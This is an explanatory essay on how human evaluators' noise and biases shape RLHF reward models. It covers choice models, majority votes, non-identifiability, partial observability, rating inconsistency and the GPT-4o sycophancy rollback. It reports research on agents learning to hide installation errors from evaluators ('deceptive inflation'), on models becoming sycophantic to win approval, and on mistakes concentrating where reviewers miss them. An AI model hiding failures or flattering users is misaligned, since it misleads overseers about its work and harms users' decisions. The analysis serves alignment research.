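The left side is the probability that an evaluator picks answer A over answer B. The rewards r(A) and r(B) measure how good each answer is, and exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The rationality parameter, β (beta), sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better answer. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 5. Larger differences are easier to see, so when β is 1 and A's reward is higher by 3, she picks A about 95% of the time.

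*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula as the one that adds no further assumptions when all we know about someone is how far her choices fall short of the best option on average. A larger average shortfall means a lower beta. This makes the formula a reasonable default when we know nothing about how people err, but psychologists know a fair amount about that.

As long as beta is above zero, the formula predicts that people will choose the better answer more than half the time. It therefore cannot account for results like the Linda problem, where 85% of people preferred the wrong option. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed beta treats every departure from the true rewards as uniform random noise.

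Choices alone aren't enough to estimate beta either, because the formula contains only the product of beta and the difference in reward. An evaluator who picks A 55% of the time may be unreliable (beta of 0.2, difference of 1) or may be comparing two nearly equal answers (beta of 1, difference of 0.2). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual practice is in effect to set beta to 1, and estimating it requires some items whose rewards are already known.

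If the same beta applies to everyone, a wrong value only rescales the rewards. It does more harm when a learner has to decide how much to trust a particular choice, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating beta is especially damaging. If a learner knows that A is either better or worse than B by 1, a single choice of A should multiply the odds that A is better by exp(beta), which is about 1.2 for an evaluator with a beta of 0.2. A learner who wrongly assumes a beta of 5 multiplies them by about 148, and so treats one unreliable choice as near proof that A is better.

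### Noise and bias in a majority vote

The kind of error an evaluator makes can matter more than the amount. Suppose two evaluators each compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, and the accurate answer is better by 1. The noisy evaluator has a beta of 0.2 and no bias, so she picks the accurate answer 55% of the time. The biased evaluator is more consistent, with a beta of 1, but she adds 1.5 to the inaccurate answer's reward for its confident tone. The inaccurate answer therefore seems better to her by 0.5, and she picks the accurate one only 38% of the time.

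| Number of evaluators voting | Majority right, noisy evaluators | Majority right, biased evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 11 | 63% | 20% |
| 101 | 84% | less than 1% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically 0% |

These figures assume that the evaluators vote independently. More votes make the noisy group more accurate and the biased group less accurate. A reward model fitted to the biased group's choices has the same problem, since extra data only reduces the uncertainty in its estimate that the confident answer is better by 0.5.

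A majority of evaluators can still pick the better answer when they share a bias. If the biased evaluators added only 0.5 for the confident tone, each would pick the accurate answer 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. A majority goes wrong on pairs where the bias is larger than the real difference in quality, so errors are most likely when the two answers are close in quality.

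Testing evaluators one at a time can also favour the wrong people when their ratings will be combined by majority vote. Suppose the confident tone belongs to the accurate answer in half of all pairs and to the inaccurate answer in the rest. The biased evaluator picks the accurate answer 92% of the time in one half and 38% in the other, or 65% overall, compared with 55% for the noisy evaluator. She is therefore the better choice for a developer who buys one rating per pair. But a majority of 101 evaluators like her is nearly always right on one half and nearly always wrong on the other, so it is right about 50% of the time overall, while a majority of 101 noisy evaluators is right 84% of the time.

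Correcting such a bias requires a different kind of data, such as items with known answers or pairs of answers that make the same claims in different tones, rather than more ratings of the same kind.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and independence

The table illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group whose members vote independently on a yes-or-no question, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If it is below one half, the majority's chance approaches zero, and a single person is more likely to be right than the majority of a larger group.

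Independence here means that once we know which answer is better, knowing one evaluator's vote does not help us predict another's. Voting in separate rooms does not guarantee this. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, write that independence fails in arguably every courtroom and many expert panels, because the members all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them, and the same applies to evaluators who read the same two answers.

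In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, competence and independence. The mixed pairs above show how this tension can arise. If we know only which answer is accurate, the biased evaluators look competent, at 65%, but their votes are not independent, because the tone sways them all in the same direction. If we also know which answer has the confident tone, their votes become independent, but their competence falls to 38% on half of the pairs. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified premises, though they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. Even that claim fails for the biased evaluators, because their bias is strong enough to make the majority wrong half of the time.

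Votes can also be correlated without leaning the same way overall. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider evaluators who work in teams with the same schedule, pay and exposure to distressing material. If 1,000 evaluators work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' judgements is 0.1, the standard survey formula gives an effective sample size of only about 48 independent people. Adding more teams averages out this error, but not a shift that all teams share. If strain affects a fifth of all ratings and makes evaluators 15 percentage points more likely to favour soothing answers, the overall preference moves by 3 points however many people take part. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF evaluators directly.

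### Why choices cannot separate values from errors

Without further assumptions, a developer cannot learn both what an evaluator wants and how she is biased from her choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour in terms of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Observers see only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any reward, some planner would produce that same behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves cannot rule out any reward.

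The table adapts their rival explanations to the biased evaluator. All five make the same predictions for every pair of answers she could see. For example, they all predict that she will pick the accurate answer 38% of the time when the other one sounds confident.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a model should give her |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Overrates a confident tone | Accurate answers |
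| Accuracy, and a confident tone even more | Makes only random slips | Confident answers, even at the expense of accuracy |
| Inaccuracy, and a hesitant tone even more | Tends to pick the opposite of what she wants | Hesitant, inaccurate answers |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Inaccuracy | Tends to pick the opposite of what she wants, and overrates a confident tone | Inaccurate answers |

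Most of these are absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Adding that she wants exactly what she chooses, or the opposite, or nothing, takes only a few more lines, so these explanations are close to the minimum. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how much she overrates tone, on which subjects and in what circumstances. The last explanation in the table takes the sensible one and reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it. This adds little more than two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

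The results about short programs hold for any reasonable programming language, though nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it but do not prove it. They base it on the amount of detail in human biases and on how much people disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier views, about what counts as rational.

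To get further, a developer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people want or how they err and cannot be learned from observation. The choice formula already contains one, because a positive beta implies that people tend to choose what they want. This assumption rules out the last three rows of the table, and assuming that tone is not part of quality rules out the second. The developer can then measure the bias with pairs that differ only in tone. The evaluator would pick the confident version 82% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of 1.5, and the developer can subtract that bias from her other choices.

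Asking the evaluator what she wants, though sensible, doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is also behaviour, and believing it requires another assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that how people describe their own values changes with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on what people are rating. Almost everyone would agree that accuracy matters more than tone in an answer about drug doses, and that accuracy can be checked in a reference work. But tone may be most of what makes a letter of condolence good, and no amount of rating data can show how much of an evaluator's liking for a warm phrase is a mistake.

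### How much a wrong model of the evaluator matters

Developers have to assume some model of the evaluator, so they need to know how badly a slightly wrong model would mislead them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for learners that infer people's preferences from their actions.

In the worst case that Hong and colleagues describe, the learner infers a reward very far from the human's true reward, even though the human behaves almost exactly as the assumed model predicts. Such a human is possible for any set of observations and any assumed model, as long as actions can vary continuously. They constructed this human by changing the probabilities of precisely the actions that the learner happens to observe, so the case is unlikely to arise naturally.

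Hong and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result. Roughly, if making an option more rewarding never makes people less inclined to choose it, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the human. This condition usually seems natural, although they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They then simulated people who are short-sighted or who overestimate their control over events, and the reward error stayed small when the error in the human model was small. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model of them came closer to how they really played.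 All of this evidence comes from real or simulated people performing a task, not from ratings.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that irrationality can even help a learner that understands it. In one of their simulations, a driver has one of four possible sets of preferences and may or may not care about speed. If she plans well ahead, she merges into the same lane either way, so watching her leaves all four sets about equally likely. If she is short-sighted, she pulls out to overtake when she cares enough about speed and merges otherwise, so watching her in effect narrows the four sets down to two.

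Noise can be informative for the same reason. An evaluator who never errs always picks the better answer, however small the difference, so her choices show only which answer is better. An evaluator with a beta of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so how often she picks it also shows how much better it is.

These benefits depend on having the right model of the human. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat systematic errors as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the human's behaviour entirely. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. But they used only simulated people, each with a single known bias, and real people have several at once, some of which nobody has yet described.

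The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the model of the human usually does little harm, and Chan and colleagues show that mistaking a bias for noise is often a large error. In the tone example, a developer who assumes a beta of 1 and no bias expects the evaluator to pick the accurate answer 73% of the time, but she picks it 38% of the time. When the model is that far off, Hong and colleagues' theorem allows a large error in the learned reward.

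A compromise is to keep the choice formula but estimate beta from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that this improves inference for many systematic biases, because the learner gives less weight to unreliable choices. Estimating beta would help only partly here. Over the mixed pairs, the biased evaluator is right 65% of the time, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.6. The learner would draw weaker conclusions from her choices, but they would still be wrong whenever the inaccurate answer sounds confident. Some researchers have therefore tried varying beta from one comparison to the next.

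### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Even an evaluator with no rationality gap can mislead the learner if she does not see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the choice formula to cover this case. The evaluator in this model compares the rewards she expects, not the true rewards. Her expectations may follow from flawless reasoning about what she saw and her prior beliefs about the AI.

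In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error message, unless the agent has used a command that hides errors. If the log shows nothing, the agent may have hidden a failure or may not have tried to install anything.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't find out that something needs fixing. Half of all attempts succeed. Before training, one in ten silent logs hides a failure, and in the rest, nothing was attempted. The evaluator correctly believes this, so she values a silent log at −0.6.

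| What the agent does | Average value as the evaluator judges it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | −0.6 | 0 |
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 0 | 0 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 2.2 | −0.5 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements teaches the agent to hide its errors. Once it always hides them, every silent log means a hidden failure, and a belief about silent logs that was accurate before training becomes badly wrong. Hiding errors would score worse than showing them only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this result deceptive inflation, because the agent raises its score by making the evaluator overestimate its performance.

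An evaluator's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. In their other example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the agent can choose to print a long report that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator doubts that an empty log means success, the agent learns to print the report every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They proved that if the evaluator always sees the same thing for a given course of events, and the feedback favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

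An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves at each stage of training would not mislead the learner, because she could work out the agent's true average performance without looking at the log. But an evaluator who knew that much would hardly need to look at any outputs.

A developer can tell the learner what the evaluator sees and believes instead of changing the evaluator. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, and in three the learner found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not. In the fourth it still hid errors, because the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the learner could not tell from the evaluator's choices how much she would mind the command. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further by representing a belief as a list of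 how strongly the evaluator thinks each relevant feature is present, but its examples are also theoretical.

### Selection pressure

The software example shows that training can make an evaluator less reliable by changing what she has to judge. Training can also make her less reliable when she sees the whole answer and has to decide whether it is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and evaluators accept 95% of the right ones. If their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, is 20%, then 17% of accepted answers are wrong. If training raises that rate to 44% and the other figures stay the same, 32% of accepted answers are wrong.

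The false positive rate can rise even if evaluators get no worse at spotting either obvious or subtle mistakes. Suppose they accept 5% of obvious mistakes and 65% of subtle ones. The false positive rate is 20% when a quarter of the wrong answers are subtle, and 44% when 65% of them are. Training that rewards acceptance favours subtle mistakes over obvious ones, so it can shift the mix towards subtle mistakes without the model intending to deceive.

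The same training also favours right answers over wrong ones. If the model learned to reproduce the mix of answers the evaluators accepted in the first case, its share of wrong answers would fall from 50% to 17%. Most of its remaining mistakes would be subtle, and the false positive rate would rise to 54%, but users would still be much better off. The danger is greatest on questions the model cannot answer any better than before, because only a more convincing style can win more acceptance there. At a false positive rate of 44%, the model would have to cut its wrong answers from 50% to 31% to keep the accepted answers as reliable as before.

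Optimisation can also exaggerate a small preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF in which the model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The biased evaluators described earlier choose the confident, inaccurate answer 62% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores it 0.5 higher than the accurate one. If the original model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the inaccurate one 88% of the time at a penalty strength of 0.25, and 99% at 0.1.

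Shapira and colleagues proved that optimising a model for reward increases a behaviour exactly when the original model's answers that show it earn higher rewards on average, with extra weight given to very high rewards. They tested this on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on these questions and correction more common on the others, as the theory predicts.

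One possible remedy is to penalise known biases in the reward, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift optimisation pressure to another. A developer who stops rewarding length, for example, may get short answers that flatter the user.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the argument about selection to AI systems that do AI safety research. They argue that optimising this research for human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that reviewers may misjudge how much separate findings support each other. Ten AI-written papers that all suggest a new system is safe are weak evidence if they share an unnoticed false assumption, much as 101 votes are weak evidence if the same tone has swayed all the voters.

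Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without measurements, though experiments in which people grade answers of known correctness have measured how training changes the false positive rate. The argument is weaker where later events expose mistakes quickly, as when a program crashes or other researchers fail to repeat a result. It is strongest for judgements such as whether an AI system is safe to release, because reviewers who get that wrong may not find out until after the release.

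## Records of real ratings: preference datasets and deployed chatbots

The choice formula assumes that a rating measures how good an evaluator thinks an answer is. If so, she should score the same answer roughly the same each time she sees it. Most preference datasets cannot show whether people do this, because hardly any raters rate the same item twice.

### Rating the same thing twice

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two public datasets that do contain repeats or near-repeats. In PRISM, people chatted with AI models and scored the answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100.

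The researchers found similar prompts using a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, where 1 means identical. For PluriHarms they lowered the threshold to 0.7, because no participant saw the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One PRISM participant saw the same reply to "Hello" three times ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

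Neither percentage reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the similarity score compared the prompts, not the answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed and may well have deserved different scores. The same problem probably affects the more striking finding that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. In a wider pool of PRISM pairs, the rate is 54% to 55% whether the similarity cut-off is 0.6 or 1. If the rate measured people's instability, it should fall as the prompts become more alike.

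The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests. In four of those, one request is worse than the other, so a difference in scores can be correct. One researcher judged the two requests in each of the other three pairs to be equivalent. On these, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| What both requests ask for | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
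|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to raise a reactor's power past its safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows have similar values in the final column, but they would affect a reward model differently. In the security pair, individual scores changed a lot between wordings while the average stayed almost the same, so this is noise that more evaluators would average out. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points. One person scored the two wordings 100 and 0, and enough others moved in the same direction that averaging would preserve the effect. This is a framing effect like those psychologists find in the laboratory, unless "ignoring alarms" in the first wording really is worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" in the second.

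### Four kinds of inconsistent rating

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether people's ratings are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They sort ratings into four categories, which they apply to the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and AI model were all identical.

| Category | Meaning | Example from PRISM, with scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
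| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because someone asked | The "Hello" exchange: 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | An answer that merely repeats the user's question: 47, 1 | 4 |
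| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not have settled | An AI agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63, 85 | 1 |

The first category comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people asked the same survey question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers on several issues. He concluded that many had no opinion to report. The second comes from psychologists such as Paul Slovic, who argued that people often form a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one.

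Each category needs a different remedy. Developers should drop non-attitudes or give them little weight, and fix the task that produced the artefacts. For constructed preferences, they should ask better questions, such as asking for separate ratings of balance and helpfulness in the Kanye West case. Only genuine preferences can be used unchanged in methods that try to represent people's differing values.

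The distinctions are useful, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each category is. The researchers inferred people's states of mind from the content, and they acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from their rule that a rating is a non-attitude if nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also looked only at inconsistent pairs, so they can't estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

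Evaluators can also be consistent and still judge badly. An evaluator who always raises the rating by the same amount for a confident tone will pass every test of this kind. So will one who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

### Are inconsistent evaluators more lenient?

The paper reports that less consistent evaluators in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm scores. The more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harshness was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent evaluators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

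This analysis measures inconsistency differently. For each person and each type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers divided the variance of that person's scores by the variance expected from the same number of their ratings picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores within a type of harm are as scattered as their scores in general. The average evaluator's ratio was clearly below 1, so most people's ratings do have some structure.

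But requests about self-harm are not all equally harmful, and someone who scores them differently may be recognising real differences between them. Some of the correlation could also come from the scale's upper limit. Suppose two people rank ten requests in the same order. The lenient one scores five mild requests 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five about self-harm 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The strict one would add 30 points to every score, but the scale stops at 100, so her scores for the self-harm requests are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Her ratio is 0.12 and the lenient person's is 0.27, so she looks more than twice as consistent, although they differ only in how strict they are.

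In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the evaluators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Small panels are unstable on close calls, so drawing from any half would probably change some verdicts, and the right comparison is with a random half. Even if the more consistent evaluators really are stricter, they may not be more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

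They found that age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in who was inconsistent. The type of harm accounted for over four times as much of the variation as the person doing the rating, which suggests that some subjects are hard for nearly everyone. A developer therefore can't solve the problem with a background questionnaire, though this finding doesn't rule out screening people by test scores.

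### Two objections to the audit

Ghafouri and colleagues give two replies to the objection that a richer noise model, such as one that estimates a separate reliability for each evaluator and each item, could account for all of this. The first is that such a model would still put all four categories on a single scale of noisiness, so it would not distinguish a rating that contains no information from one that is informative only for a particular wording. The second is that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards leniency. The first reply seems stronger, given the doubts about how much of that lean is real.

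Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of the cases. The researchers reply that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with the content and the wording. This doesn't rule out inattention, since someone can pass an attention check and still not think about a greeting. The cause may not matter much for training a reward model, because neither careless nor indifferent scores measure quality.

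Checking for these problems is fairly cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between a rating and its repeat, so that people don't repeat their first score from memory.

### How working conditions and instructions affect ratings

A person's ratings might also change because her state has changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that evaluators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user first and leave advice for later. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the rating work or carry over from other jobs, since the same contractors also employ people to label violent and abusive material.

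Even the 3-point shift in the earlier example could matter after training. If evaluators would otherwise be evenly split between two answers, the shift raises the comforting answer's reward by 0.12 relative to the other's. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a model that would otherwise give the two answers equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed this hypothesis and a plan to test it, but they have not yet measured any effect on evaluators. The planned audit would give AI models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. If strained evaluators have shaped a model, these features should be strong on the distressing prompts and near normal on the neutral ones. The pilot would use three training stages of the open model Tulu 3. Because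 GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3, the pilot can test the audit's measurements but not the claim about human evaluators. The most direct test would check whether evaluators' preference for comforting answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only companies with records of individual evaluators can run that test.

Instructions shape ratings too. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as part survey research, because developers collect and combine people's judgements, and part content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say. Developers tell evaluators in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or average away much of the disagreement. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey research standards in what the questions measure, which population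 the evaluators represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

Experimental evidence supports treating ratings this way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changes to the interface and to training shifted the preferences people expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same.

Instructions to evaluators complicate any attempt to identify rationality gaps from a dataset. If a company tells evaluators to prefer cautious answers, ratings that favour caution reflect that instruction rather than an error of reasoning. An outsider who sees the ratings without the instructions can't tell which is the cause.

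### How ratings come to reward agreement

Sycophancy is the most studied bias that evaluators might pass on to a model. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants trained with human feedback and found sycophancy in all of them. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

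To see whether the ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

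They also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user's mistake and one that corrected it and explained why. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

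The crowd workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery probably doesn't explain their errors. More likely, the answers that agreed with those users convinced some of the workers. Sycophantic answers can therefore get high ratings either because users like to hear that they are right or because third parties can't tell that the users are wrong. Better-informed evaluators would help with the second problem, but not necessarily with the first.

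Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy already existed before this training, though, and using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced some forms of it. Human ratings probably contributed, but they were not the only cause.

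Much early work did not separate agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, which is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between the answers of two AI models. Community Alignment contains the choices of 3,603 paid evaluators in five countries. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), these evaluators were asked for their own opinion rather than given a set of criteria.

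| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

If we leave out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They cite a study of four datasets by the Stanford researcher Myra Cheng and others, which also found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic.

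The exceptions are large enough to matter. When users made invalid claims about moral questions or their relationships, the answer chosen in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and 2.3 points in the other direction in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, while the Community Alignment evaluators may have been thinking about values more explicitly. But those evaluators were also giving their own opinions, so this explanation is uncertain. The two answers in an Arena vote also usually come from different AI models, so the more agreeable one may have won for some other quality.

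A preference that looks weak in an audit of ratings isn't necessarily harmless, because it can grow in the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse. A 59% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.36. If a reward model assigned all of that difference to agreement, and the original model agreed half of the time, the share of agreeing answers would rise to 81% at a penalty strength of 0.25, and to 97% at 0.1. These figures are an upper range and not a forecast, because real training has many other rewards that affect the same answers.

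### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

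A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

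Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users seemed to like it.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people tend to like agreeable answers, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about reward models, which developers usually test on more ratings from the same pool of evaluators.

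OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good, give more weight to expert testers, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback, weighting users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

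The episode is only suggestive evidence about human feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account includes an estimate of how much each change contributed. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The episode does show that a harmful model trained with a reward based on ordinary users' reactions can pass a large company's checks and reach hundreds of millions of people.

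### How people rate advice that flatters them

OpenAI's accounts don't show how sycophantic answers affect the people who approve of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both the approval and the effect in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*.

One study began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were. On average, eleven AI models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's vote doesn't prove who was right, and it probably reflects American norms, but the voters had no stake in the dispute.

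In the first of two experiments that followed, 804 people read about such a dispute and then saw an AI reply that either took the user's side or agreed with the forum. They answered questions as if they were the user. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers assigned each person to either a version of the AI set up to be sycophantic or one set up not to be. The table gives the difference sycophancy made on scales from 1 to 7.

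| Measure | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People who received the sycophantic answers also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. These results held across personalities and attitudes to AI, so the effect is not limited to especially vulnerable users. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view, which may partly explain why its users were less willing to make amends.

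The last row of the table is the most worrying for a developer collecting ratings, although the effect is modest. The statistical uncertainty in the second experiment suggests that someone who used the sycophantic version would give a higher quality rating than someone who used the other version about six times in ten. That is close to the 59% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, although the match may be a coincidence. A preference of this size is easy to miss in any one conversation, but a reward model trained on thousands of them would readily learn it.

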